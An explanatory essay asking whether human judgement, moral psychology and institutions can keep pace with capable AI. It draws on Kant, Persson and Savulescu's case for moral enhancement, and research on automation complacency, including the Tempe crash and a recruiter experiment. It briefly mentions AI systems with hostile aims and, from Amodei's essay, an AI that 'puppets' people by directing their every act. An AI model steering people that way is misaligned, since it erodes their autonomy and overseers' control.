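# Can human judgement, moral maturity and institutions keep pace with capable AI?

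## What would it mean for people to keep pace with AI?

The question of whether people can keep pace with artificial intelligence (AI) is a recent form of an older worry, that human beings build powerful things faster than they learn to manage them. The biologist Edward O. Wilson expressed that worry on 9 September 2009, on stage at Harvard with James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. When the moderator asked whether humanity would solve the crises of the next hundred years, Wilson said yes, "if we are honest and smart", but that the real problem was that "we have paleolithic emotions; medieval institutions; and god-like technology". *James Watson and Edward O. Wilson*, Harvard Magazine's report of the evening, also gives his remedy, self-understanding. He thought people would stay on thin ground until they could answer rationally where they come from, who they are and where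 they are going. *The Social Conquest of Earth*, a review in the Washington Independent Review of Books, records that Wilson used the line again in a 2012 book, with "Stone Age" in place of "paleolithic".

Wilson's sentence is more a slogan than an argument, and he was not talking about AI. Few working institutions are literally medieval, and people have learned to drive on motorways despite their Stone Age emotions. But the sentence usefully separates three things that change at different speeds. Emotions evolve over many generations, though upbringing and training can change how people act on them within one lifetime. Courts, schools and regulators take years to rewrite their rules. AI developers improve their models within months. So a person who grows fond of a chatbot is responding with emotions that evolved long before chatbots existed, and a regulator may finish a rule after the system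 it was meant for has left the market. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have based a full argument on a mismatch of this kind.

People who build AI now ask the same question. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that humanity was about to receive almost unimaginable power, and that it was unclear whether its social, political and technological systems "possess the maturity to wield it". The title comes from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer would like to ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence. Much of the essay concerns large dangers, such as AI systems with hostile aims, new weapons and mass unemployment. A shorter part near the end, closer to ordinary life, imagines people "puppeted" by an AI system that watches everything they do and tells them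 what to say and do next. Its advice isn't bad and their lives go well, but they no longer run those lives themselves, and they lack freedom or any pride of accomplishment.

In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) called the essay as much a marketing message as a call to action, because Anthropic promotes itself as a safety-focused company, but added that this did not make Amodei insincere. Kahn also checked Amodei's early 2025 forecast that AI would write up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. This came largely true inside Anthropic, but in most other businesses the share was about 20% to 40%. Adoption lagged even though the capability arrived roughly on time, which is a reason to consider them separately when judging how fast people must adapt.

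Both AI's abilities and its use have grown by December 2026. In January Amodei described models as beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and AI systems have since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had about 400 million weekly users in February 2025 and more than 900 million a year later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late*. In December 2026 the Chinese news site DoNews, in *ChatGPT Weekly Users Exceed 1.2 Billion*, relayed a Bloomberg report that put the figure above 1.2 billion, with more than 100 million of them paying. Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of the world's working-age people used AI in the second quarter of 2026, but use varies by region. IT之家 (ITHome), in *Microsoft Report: Global Working-Age AI Adoption Reaches 18.8%* (2026), gives Microsoft's averages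 as 28.8% for the Global North and 16.2% for the Global South, with the United States at 33.0%. On those numbers, about four in five working-age people do not use AI yet and have hardly begun to adapt to it.

### Maturity and autonomy

"Maturity" in Amodei's sentence covers at least two abilities. Cognitive maturity is the ability and readiness to judge for oneself, including knowing when to rely on another source and when to withhold judgement. Moral maturity is the ability to see what matters morally in a situation, reason about it and take responsibility for the decision. People can have one without the other. A gifted diagnostician may fail to notice that a patient is frightened, and a conscientious juror may be unable to evaluate a statistical argument.

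Both abilities serve autonomy, which means forming one's own beliefs, values and decisions and acting on them. A person can take a great deal of advice and still be autonomous. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by a large international group of experts, divides autonomy into authenticity and agency. Authenticity is having values and motives that are one's own rather than the product of manipulation or deception. Agency is the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out one's choices. The report treats competence, which includes understanding, planning and self-regulation, as the basis of both. It also notes that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy for interactions between people and AI, which makes any loss of it hard to measure.

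Adults can lack cognitive maturity, and Immanuel Kant gave the classic description of how that happens. His 1784 essay *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* defined immaturity as "the inability to make use of one's own understanding" without someone else's guidance. His examples are relying on a book instead of one's own understanding, on a pastor instead of one's own conscience, and on a doctor to decide what to eat. Someone who has all three can give up the tedious business of thinking, Kant wrote, "if only I can pay". The book replaces cognitive maturity, the pastor replaces moral maturity, and the doctor makes the daily practical choices. A chatbot offers something like all three services in one place, at any hour and often for free.

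Kant objects to letting books and doctors do our understanding for us, not to consulting them. He calls immaturity "self-incurred" when a person has the understanding but lacks the resolution and courage to use it, and he blames laziness and cowardice. But he adds that someone who has lived long enough under guidance grows fond of it and becomes, for the present, "truly incapable" of using his own reason, because nobody ever let him try. Kant compares such people to toddlers in a walking cart, who would learn to walk after a few falls if their minders allowed it.

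A research review in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) finds that heavier users of AI tend to show weaker critical thinking. It also finds that these comparisons do not establish that anyone's skill declined, because they are made at a single moment, and weaker critical thinkers may simply use AI more.

Kant thought individuals would struggle to work their way out of immaturity alone, but a public would almost inevitably do so, though "only gradually", if its rulers left it free to argue in print. A revolution could bring down a despot, he wrote, and still leave people's way of thinking unreformed, with new prejudices replacing the old. He was writing about religion under Frederick the Great and could accept slow progress. Slow progress is a much bigger problem when people are trying to keep pace with an AI they rely on for guidance, because it improves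 every few months.

### Three readings of "keep pace"

Keeping pace could mean matching AI's abilities. By that standard people will fail. The "powerful AI" that Amodei expects within a few years is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed and runs in millions of copies. Even if his dates are wrong, education will not enable people to match it.

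Keeping pace could also mean improving as fast as AI does, from any starting point. This would not be much easier. Amodei points out that three years before his essay, AI struggled with elementary school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code. A child who starts with that arithmetic needs well over a decade to reach research mathematics, and the next child has to start from nothing, whereas developers can copy a trained model as often as they like. AI's weaknesses also give people little lasting advantage, because developers collect tasks that expose a weakness and train the next model on them. Amodei says most such gaps close quickly, often within a few months.

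A third possibility is that people stay competent enough to decide when to rely on AI. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI systems, lists the work left to the user: deciding what to delegate, assessing the results and recognising when something needs a closer look. People can do this without outperforming the AI. A homeowner who cannot rewire a house can still ask for the electrician's licence, notice if the lights flicker afterwards and call someone else. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Sometimes the competent response is to suspend judgement and decline to answer because one does not know enough.

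Autonomy depends on this competence and hardly at all on winning the other two contests. A woman who knows less tax law than her accountant is no less autonomous, even if the accountant is a program. She does lose autonomy if she can no longer tell which questions to hand over, or if she simply adopts the accountant's opinions about what to do with her money. In Bengio and colleagues' terms, she has lost her competence, and authenticity and agency depend on competence.

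Even if AI becomes better than people at everything, including judging when they should rely on it, they still need some grounds for trusting it with that decision. Handing the decision over may work well for some narrow matters. But someone who has given up looking for grounds cannot notice when the system's output serves its maker's interests instead of hers. The case for handing over is weaker still for questions of value. Good information can improve a decision about whether to forgive a brother or leave a safe job, but an excellent answer from elsewhere does not become the person's own decision just because it is excellent, as Amodei's example of puppeted people illustrates.

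A more troubling difficulty is that the standard for keeping pace changes as AI does. To know when to rely on a system, people need fairly recent knowledge of what it does well. A rule of thumb learned on one model, such as that it gets sums wrong, may be false of its successor. So although people need not improve as fast as AI does, their understanding of it cannot fall too far behind.

### Four ways of leaning on a machine

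Researchers have separate names for several habits that look similar from outside. Suppose a woman uses an AI assistant to deal with her electricity bills. Automation complacency is checking an automated system too little because it has usually worked. She is complacent if she stops looking at her bills because the assistant has read them correctly for a year. Automation bias is giving a system's output too much weight against other evidence. She shows this bias if the assistant's summary shows twice the usage that her meter does and she believes the summary. Cognitive offloading is giving a defined mental task to an external aid while continuing to reason for oneself. She does this if she picks two tariffs, has the assistant do the sums, and then weighs the saving against the longer contract herself. Cognitive surrender, which Shaw and Nave named in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*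 (2026), is adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. She does this if she asks which tariff to take, takes it, and later defends the choice as her own opinion.

Complacency and bias are easy to confuse. Complacency means never looking at the evidence, while bias means looking at it and siding with the machine anyway. They may need different remedies. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* links complacency especially to low individual accountability, which suggests that making a particular person answer for the result may help. That would do less for someone who has checked the evidence and still trusts the machine.

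The distinction between offloading and surrender matters most for autonomy, and Shaw and Nave base it on the steps a person takes to answer a question. In offloading, she thinks about the question, consults the AI, and thinks again before answering. In surrender, she has a moment's intuition, consults the AI, and gives its response as her answer. Their examples of offloading are the calculator and satellite navigation. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students' mathematics, calculators, spreadsheets and search engines took over narrow steps and left the reasoning to the student, while generative AI can do the reasoning as well. A person can therefore use the same assistant for either offloading or surrender, and having it on her phone doesn't show which is her habit.

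Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Bengio and colleagues apply "cognitive offloading" to any delegation of mental work that reduces a person's own engagement, which would include both tariff decisions. Two studies of offloading may therefore be measuring different behaviour. Shaw and Nave also distinguish surrender from automation bias, because they see bias as a matter of particular errors, whereas surrender is a broader disposition to let the system do the thinking.

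Shaw and Nave do not call surrender irrational. When a system is statistically better than the person, deferring to it may be the best available policy, and the woman who takes the recommended tariff may well save money. As long as the assistant is right, her bills get paid whichever habit she has. The two habits lead to different results when it is wrong, and Shaw and Nave warn that by then she may not know she had deferred.

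## Is technology outrunning human moral psychology?

People complained that technology had outrun morality long before Wilson spoke of paleolithic emotions. Two versions of the complaint from the 1920s are still useful because they disagree about which part of human life is slow to change. In *Icarus or The Future of Science*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell (1924) blamed instinct. He argued that an animal species in a stable environment reaches a balance between its passions and its conditions of life, and that a sudden change in those conditions upsets it. Wolves need a fierce hunger because they struggle to find food. Dogs inherited that hunger, so they overeat when their owners let them. Humans have instincts of power and rivalry, and industry gave them the means to indulge these, so Russell saw the human danger as "over-fighting".

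Russell considered a biological cure. If kindliness depends on the glands, he wrote, a secret society of physiologists could kidnap the world's rulers and inject them with a drug that made them benevolent. But the physiologists would have to inject themselves first. Otherwise they would rather make their fortunes "by injecting military ferocity into recruits", because only people who were already kind would put the drug to kind use.

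Two years earlier the American sociologist William Ogburn had also thought that human biology had probably changed little since the last ice age, but his hypothesis of "cultural lag" was that laws, customs and institutions fall behind machines and factories. His most detailed case was industrial accidents. He estimated that by 1850–70 American industry was injuring enough workers to justify laws that compensated them automatically, yet most industrial states had no such law until shortly before 1915. In the meantime an injured worker had to sue, and for much of that time the employer could avoid liability by showing that a fellow worker had been careless. The idea of automatic compensation was already available, since Germany had a scheme in 1884. Ogburn attributed the delay to the fact that most state legislatures met only every two years, that the injured belonged to one class while the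 whole society had to approve the change, and that people were attached to the old rules.

Many intellectuals kept using the idea even though critics called it subjective, according to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of its long popularity. The critics had a point, because anyone can look up when a state passed its law, but the date when it should have done so depends on how many deaths one considers too many. Ogburn estimated that there were about 3,500 deaths in 1870 by applying a much later accident rate to the workforce of the time.

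The disagreement matters because the remedy depends on whether laws or instincts are slower to adapt. Legislatures can try to work faster, but if instincts are the problem, better laws may not be enough, and a biological remedy like Russell's injection may need serious consideration.

### Persson and Savulescu's argument

Persson and Savulescu (2012) do take it seriously in *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*, a chapter of their book *Unfit for the Future*. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

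1. Human moral psychology evolved in small, close-knit groups with primitive tools, and it has stayed fundamentally the same.
2. It therefore favours the near and the few. People care most about their own circle and the near future, feel little more for a million sufferers than for a handful, and feel little responsibility for harm that they merely allow or cause jointly with others.
3. Technology has extended people's power across the planet and far into the future. Since the middle of the twentieth century it has also enabled a few people to cause "Ultimate Harm", which means making worthwhile life on Earth impossible for good.
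4. Moral education works too slowly to close this gap in time. Liberal democracies will not close it either, because their governments depend on voters who have the same limits.
5. People therefore need stronger altruism and a stronger sense of justice, and researchers should look for biomedical ways to produce them.

Biomedical moral enhancement means using drugs or genetic engineering to strengthen moral motives. The chapter's conclusion about it is more modest than the chapter's reputation suggests. Persson and Savulescu admit that it is "practically impossible at present" and may arrive too late to help. They expect traditional moral education to play a part, "perhaps the largest part". They argue that the danger is grave enough to justify exploring every way out, which is hard to object to. Their stronger claim, that civilisation probably won't survive without biomedical help, depends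 on all the earlier premises being true.

### Does an old psychology have to be a fixed one?

Hardly anyone disputes that human beings evolved in small groups. Savulescu and Persson (2012) say in *Unfit for the future*, a magazine summary of their case, that people lived this way for the vast majority of the species' roughly 150,000 years. The dispute is over whether human psychology stayed the same as the groups grew.

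In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that an adaptation need not be rigid. Water fleas, for example, grow armour only when they detect predators. Buchanan and Powell think hostility to outsiders works in a similar way. People become more tribal when they grow up amid signs of the dangers that outsiders once brought, such as infectious disease, scarcity and stories of enemy groups. Where medicine, the rule of law and trade remove those signs, people can come to sympathise with a wider range of others. On this view, people can change the psychology by changing the conditions, without drugs.

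Persson and Savulescu have replied that they never took moral attitudes to be immune to culture, and in their chapter they do describe human beings as malleable by the norms they grow up with. They accept Buchanan and Powell's explanation but consider it incomplete. Buchanan and Powell also think that altruism is parochial at root, and Persson and Savulescu reasonably ask how such a disposition could ever stretch to all of humanity. Buchanan and Powell answer that people can also criticise their own norms, and that they do this on a large scale only once they are reasonably safe. The details of the theory are still unproven (Buchanan and Powell acknowledge that it is unclear exactly how signs of disease affect attitudes), but the widening of moral concern that the theory is meant to explain did happen.

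The bias towards the near and the few is harder to dismiss. Persson and Savulescu point out that rich countries have long had the means to prevent much of the world's starvation and disease but have not fully used them. Favouring one's own children is also not a response to an outside threat, so safety alone won't remove the bias. Buchanan and Powell reply that institutions can work around such biases. For example, a judge may love her brother more than any stranger, but the rules keep her from hearing his case. They add that much of the American opposition to action on climate change comes from false beliefs about the evidence, which more altruism would not correct.

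### Is it easier to harm than to help?

Persson and Savulescu argue that technology is outrunning human moral psychology because harm is easier to cause than benefit. A random change to a complex working system is more likely to damage it than to improve it. They grant that violence has become less common over the centuries, but the number of people killed also depends on how effective weapons are, and weapons keep improving. They are inclined to think that technology became bad for humanity on balance when it first made Ultimate Harm (the permanent end of worthwhile life on Earth) possible.

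The bioethicist John Harris has disputed the asymmetry between doing harm and doing good by pointing to smallpox and polio, an example Carter and Gordon list in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*. Eradicating smallpox, which had killed hundreds of millions of people, was an enormous benefit, but it took health workers in many countries years. The fear about weapons is that a handful of people could do great harm in an afternoon. Harris shows that science can do good on a vast scale, but not that a few people can do it as quickly as they can do harm.

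This premise weakens the case for moral enhancement, though, because making most people kinder will not prevent a catastrophe that a few people are enough to cause. Persson and Savulescu recognize this, and they call for extensive state surveillance that would set aside what citizens now regard as a right to privacy. Surveillance would therefore do more than moral enhancement to stop a lone terrorist. Moral enhancement could more plausibly help with climate change, where the harm comes from the ordinary habits of billions of people.

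### How fast does morality change?

Persson and Savulescu say that morality has improved far less than technology in the 2,500 years since the first great moral teachers. They explain the difference by how each passes from one generation to the next. A student can learn in a term what took mathematicians centuries to discover, and can use a machine after brief training. But a person who has spent a lifetime becoming patient and fair can pass on little of that to her grandchildren, who have to develop these qualities themselves.

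They also don't expect democracy to make up the difference. BioEdge's *Are drugs or democracy our bulwark against the apocalypse?* quotes their prediction that democracy is likely to "bring history to an end" by failing to limit climate change. Buchanan and Powell can point to democracy's better record on war. Developed democracies almost never fight one another, although researchers still argue about why.

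Buchanan and Powell also object to the 2,500-year average. They think most moral progress came in roughly the last 250 years, once states, markets and courts had created conditions in which moral arguments could change what people did. If they are right, the long average badly understates how fast morality can improve. But technology also accelerated most in that period, so the gap between technology and morality could have widened even while people were behaving better, as Persson and Savulescu believe it did.

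The British abolition of slavery, one of Buchanan and Powell's main examples, gives a better idea of the speed. Campaigners founded their committee against the slave trade in London in 1787. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire, though the compulsory "apprenticeships" that replaced it lasted until 1838. Getting from organised campaign to legal freedom took about fifty years, roughly as long as Ogburn's lag in compensating injured workers. Human biology cannot have changed noticeably in that time, so it was not what had kept slavery going. But fifty years is most of a lifetime, and many of the people the campaigners set out to free died before 1838.

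Parliament outlawed slave owning without waiting for slave owners to become kinder. It paid them £20 million in compensation and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. This looks more like Ogburn's kind of change than Russell's, because the law bound people whose feelings had not yet changed.

In the United States, by contrast, technology helped entrench slavery during the same decades. The cotton gin, which Eli Whitney patented in 1794, made cotton grown by enslaved workers much more profitable, and slavery expanded faster than reformers could end it. The country's enslaved population rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860.

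Moral progress can also reverse, much more quickly than it is made. Persson and Savulescu write of the "frightening speed" with which people return to barbarity when political conditions allow it. One of their examples is Rwanda, where killers murdered hundreds of thousands of people in about a hundred days in 1994. Buchanan and Powell also consider progress fragile. They think people stop noticing the institutions that support it, and so don't see when someone starts dismantling them.

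### Would the drugs work?

The best-known candidate is oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding. Persson and Savulescu describe an experiment by Kosfeld and colleagues in which one player, the investor, chose how much money to give a partner. The partner received three times that sum and decided how much to return. Investors who had inhaled oxytocin gave significantly more than those who had inhaled a placebo.

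A later experiment on oxytocin by de Dreu and colleagues was less encouraging. Participants considered dilemmas in which one person had to die to save a larger group. Those on oxytocin were more willing to sacrifice someone of a different race than someone of their own, while race made no significant difference to those on the placebo. So the hormone strengthened a bias that moral enhancement is supposed to weaken. Persson and Savulescu report this result themselves and conclude that oxytocin would have to accompany reasoning about why race doesn't matter. Buchanan and Powell are more pessimistic, arguing that if altruism and hostility to outsiders develop from the same biological roots, a drug that boosts one may boost the other.

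Even an effective drug would run into Russell's difficulty with the physiologists. Andersson argues in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable* that morally deficient people would have to design the programme and run the institution in charge of it. Persson and Savulescu call this the bootstrapping problem and do not claim to have solved it. Moral education has the same problem, as Andersson concedes in the discussion below the post, but a pupil can at least stop listening to a lecture. Buchanan and Powell add that treating whole nations quickly would take extraordinary international cooperation, and a world capable of that would already have much of what the drugs were meant to achieve.

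### The freedom to do wrong

Harris's best-known objection would apply even if the drugs worked perfectly. Borrowing from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, he argues that the ability to stand is worthless "without freedom to fall", meaning that a person deserves no credit for doing right if she could not have chosen to do wrong.

Persson and Savulescu answer with a kind of thought experiment that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made famous. Someone weighs the reasons and decides to do the right thing. Unknown to her, a mechanism in her brain would have forced that decision if she had begun to choose otherwise, but it never had to act. She was not free to fall, yet she seems to deserve full credit. This counts against Harris's claim as he put it, but it is less help in defending a drug, because a drug would alter the motives that produce the decision, while the mechanism stays idle.

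Persson and Savulescu need a second argument to show that. They argue that enhanced people would act for the same reasons as people who are good by nature. Nobody thinks a naturally kind woman is less free than a cruel one just because she finds cruelty unthinkable. Parents and teachers also shape children's motives without their consent, and those children still grow up to be responsible adults. Persson and Savulescu would give some children moral bioenhancement on the same grounds.

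Savulescu, Douglas and Persson suggest in *Reply to Commentaries* that a treatment most plausibly respects a person's autonomy when she freely chooses it and it weakens a desire that was restricting her autonomy. This would cover a man who takes a pill to control a temper he hates, but not people whom the state treats for their own good. The three philosophers accept that some treatments might be justified even if they undermine autonomy. Harris's worry applies most strongly to a compulsory programme, which is also the only kind likely to reach enough people in time.

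### From bombs and carbon to AI

Persson and Savulescu wrote with nuclear weapons and climate change in mind, and only part of their argument applies to AI. The premise about Ultimate Harm applies to deliberate misuse. An AI system that helped a small group design a weapon would give more power to fewer people, and copying software is much easier than enriching uranium. But their argument assumes that technology does nothing until a person uses it. It is of little use against AI systems with hostile aims of their own, one of the dangers in Amodei's essay, because making people kinder would not change those aims.

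The bias towards the near and the few matters less for everyday reliance on AI than for climate change. The victims of climate change are mostly far away or not yet born, so preventing it requires unusual concern for strangers. Someone who relies too much on AI mainly harms herself, or the patients, clients and children close to her, so self-interest and affection already give her reasons to be careful. Impatience is still a problem, because an assistant saves her an hour today and any loss of skill may not show for years. Emotional attachment may be another, since people can't easily feel anything for carbon dioxide but may feel too much for a chatbot.

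Persson and Savulescu also describe moral enhancement as largely a matter of getting people to do what they already believe is right. But with AI, people often don't know that anything is wrong. Carter and Gordon, who argue that moral and cognitive improvement can't be separated cleanly, imagine a woman called Matilda who asks a newspaper columnist how to live well. She gets a long list of good advice and follows it without asking why any of it is true. Matilda needs to understand the advice well enough to notice when some of it is bad. She doesn't need more altruism, and a drug that made her more trusting could leave her worse off.

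The premise that moral education is slow applies with more force to AI than to bombs or carbon, because AI changes within months, while abolition and workers' compensation each took about half a century. Persson and Savulescu explained the slowness partly by arguing that moral competence, unlike mathematics, cannot be built into devices that help later generations. AI systems that give moral advice at least put that claim in doubt. Their pessimism about democracy applies only partly to AI, because a small number of companies build the most capable models, whereas billions of people burn fuel. A legislature could therefore change what those companies do without first changing the moral feelings of a whole population, though rivalry between nations, which worried Russell most, could still discourage it from trying.

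Persson and Savulescu's case for biomedical moral enhancement does not apply to AI, because enhancement would take too long. Nobody has a suitable drug, and they expect treatment to work best in childhood. Even if a drug existed, a child treated today would not be old enough to vote for about eighteen years.

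## Why do people stop checking machines that usually work?

People stop checking a reliable machine mainly because they stop finding mistakes. Suppose a bookkeeper's firm buys software that reads invoices and enters the amounts in the accounts. In the first week she compares every entry with the invoice and finds a few mistakes. The supplier fixes the software, and over the next months she compares hundreds of entries and finds none. She has other work to do, so she starts glancing at the entries instead of reading them, and eventually she doesn't look at them at all. Then the software misses a decimal point and the firm pays £48,000 on a bill for £480, an error she could have caught in seconds.

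This is automation complacency. The bookkeeper worked hard all year and never decided to be careless, though the word "complacency" suggests smugness or laziness. Psychologists have mostly explained lapses like hers by how human attention works.

### The monitor's job

Engineers faced this problem long before capable AI existed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described chemical plants and similar industries where designers had automated normal running and left a human operator to watch the controls and step in if something went wrong. She thought this took away the easy parts of the operator's job and made the difficult parts harder.

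Watching for rare events is one of the hard parts of monitoring a machine. In Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, volunteers watched a clock hand for an occasional double jump. After half an hour they still caught most of the jumps, though fewer than at the start. Bainbridge cited these experiments when she wrote that it is "impossible" for even a highly motivated person to keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. "Impossible" is too strong for Mackworth's results, but his jumps came many times an hour, while a serious fault in a well-run plant may come once in several years.

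Plants therefore use alarms, but somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Bainbridge did not expect operators to watch the alarms any better than they watched the plant. Some managers made operators write down the readings at regular intervals to force them to look, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault from an operator who does look. If a valve is slowly failing, the controller compensates for it, and the readings stay normal until the controller no longer can.

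Bainbridge's deepest objection would apply even to an operator who never got bored. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks him to judge whether those decisions are right. If the computer works faster than he can and takes more into account, he cannot follow it step by step. He can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and it is unclear why his judgement should be good enough for that if it was not good enough to make the decisions. She called this "an impossible task". The computers she had in mind followed rules that an engineer had written and could explain. Someone who asks an AI model for a thousand lines of code also has to judge the results, but without such rules to help.

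### Where the attention goes

Ten years later, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) ran the classic experiment on complacency. Volunteers at a simple flight simulator had to keep a target centred, manage the fuel and watch the engine gauges. A computer detected and corrected most engine faults, and the volunteers had to catch the ones it missed. The computer's reliability stayed the same for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others. Those with the alternating computer caught about four in five of the faults it missed, while those with the constant one caught about a third. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

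The researchers then had other volunteers monitor only the gauges. These volunteers caught nearly all the failures, whether or not the computer's reliability varied. So in half-hour sessions, trusting a computer whose reliability stayed constant did little harm unless something else competed for people's attention.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the research, explains complacency mainly in terms of attention. A person with several tasks learns which ones need her attention. The target drifts off centre within seconds if she neglects it, but when she neglects the gauges, usually nothing happens, because the computer has dealt with the fault. She therefore looks at the gauges less, and the longer nothing goes wrong, the more justified this seems. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded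 that simple practice does not overcome it, which makes sense if practice mostly consists of more time in which nothing goes wrong.

Having several tasks may not be essential, though. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 more recent studies, cites earlier work by Lyell and Coiera which found that people also trust automation too much when they have only one task, if checking it is mentally demanding. This is closer to working with AI than the flight simulator is. A lawyer reviewing a contract drafted by an AI system has only one task, but reading the contract carefully is hard, and skimming it is much easier.

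Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into two types. Romeo and Conti define an error of omission as failing to act because the system gave no alert. An error of commission is doing the wrong thing because the system recommended it, without checking the recommendation against other information. For example, a pharmacist who uses software to flag dangerous drug combinations commits an error of omission if she hands over a dangerous pair because no warning appeared. She commits an error of commission if she withholds a safe drug because the software wrongly flagged it. Complacency easily leads to errors of omission, because someone who has stopped looking can't notice a missing warning. Errors of commission can result from complacency too, or from automation bias, in which a person looks at the contrary evidence and believes the machine anyway.

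### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed an operator to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving. The operator had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg. This was a fatal error of omission, because the system gave no useful warning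 and the operator, who was supposed to spot hazards without one, wasn't watching the road.

The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It also listed contributing causes, including Uber's lack of adequate mechanisms for dealing with operators' "automation complacency". Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and it rarely reviewed the footage from the cameras pointed at its operators.

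One crash can't show how common complacency is, and a phone is more tempting than a fuel gauge, so it would also be fair to call this ordinary negligence. But the automation made the negligence easier to keep up. A driver who keeps looking at her phone in an ordinary car soon drifts out of her lane, and the fright may teach her to stop. The Uber car stayed in its lane whether or not the operator looked up, so she didn't get that warning.

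### What a check costs

Watching the road in Tempe would have taken very little effort compared with what was at stake. Many other checks are not worth making, and a simple calculation helps to show which checks are worthwhile.

Suppose that checking one piece of a system's output takes two minutes and always finds the error if there is one. If the system errs once in 20 cases, a person finds an error every 40 minutes of checking, on average. If it errs once in 1,000 cases, she finds one about every 33 hours. Each check is just as tedious, but only a fiftieth as likely to find an error.

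If her time is worth £30 an hour, each check costs £1. Spending those 33 hours makes sense when the chance of an error, multiplied by the cost of missing it, is more than £1 per check.

| Cost of one missed error | System errs once in 20 | System errs once in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| £2 (a misspelt name in an internal memo) | Expected loss 10p: don't check | Expected loss 0.2p: don't check |
| £200 (a parcel sent to the wrong address) | Expected loss £10: check | Expected loss 20p: don't check |
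| £100,000 (a large payment to the wrong account) | Expected loss £5,000: check | Expected loss £100: check |

By this reasoning, it is often reasonable to check less. Once the system's error rate has fallen to one in 1,000, someone who still reads every memo for misspelt names is wasting her time. Treating the payments like the memos is reckless, but it is an easy mistake to make because a habit formed on hundreds of memos can carry over to payments of any size.

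People also rarely know how often a system errs. One that errs once in 100 cases has about a 60% chance of passing fifty checks in a row, and even one that errs once in 20 has about an 8% chance. Fifty checks without an error feel like strong evidence that a system can be trusted, but they aren't enough to tell a system that is reliable enough to leave unchecked from one that errs ten times as often.

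The number of errors also depends on the number of tasks. If people stop checking a new system that is fifty times more reliable than the old one, and give it fifty times as much work, it will make as many errors as the old one did, all of them unchecked.

Finally, the calculation assumes that checks catch every error. If they catch only half, the time needed to find one in the better system doubles to about 67 hours. Bainbridge's argument suggests that checks will work least well on the most reliable systems, where there are the fewest errors to find.

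### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In the table, the person who does the checking also bears the loss from a missed error. Employees, however, often do the checking while someone else bears most of the loss. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, built a mathematical model of the consequences of this arrangement and tested it on professional recruiters.

In the model, a recruiter has to decide whether a candidate is good. An AI system gives her a signal, from which she works out the probability that he is. She can follow the signal or make an effort that reveals the right answer for certain. A right answer is worth 1 to her, and making the effort subtracts *C* from that. The effort is worthwhile only when the probability lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. If *C* is 0.1, for example, she checks for herself when the signal leaves her between 10% and 90% sure that the candidate is good,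 and otherwise she follows the signal.

When the AI is more accurate, the recruiter is nearly sure more often, so she checks less often and the AI's confident mistakes get through. She would check everything if the AI were useless and wouldn't need to check anything if it were perfect. The combined accuracy of recruiter and AI is therefore lowest somewhere in between, so improving a mediocre AI can make the final decisions worse. Her choice is reasonable because she gains more from the effort she saves than she loses from the extra mistakes, though her employer may disagree.

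In an experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software job, judging only mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested adults' skills, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked without AI, and the rest got recommendations from one of three AIs, which were right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. He told them how accurate their AI was, and they could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback on each, and only the last 32 counted.

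As the model predicted, recruiters with the 75% AI spent longer on each application and opened more of its sections than recruiters with the 85% AI. They even spent longer than recruiters with no AI.

The result for accuracy is much weaker. Dell'Acqua reports that recruiters with the worse AI outperformed those with the better one, a result that the HBS AI Institute's summary for managers, *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, calls "clear and striking". But Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from his reading of the paper's tables that recruiters were right 75.4% of the time with the worse AI, 74.4% with the better AI and 72.3% with none. The difference between the two AI groups was statistically significant only on a scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it.

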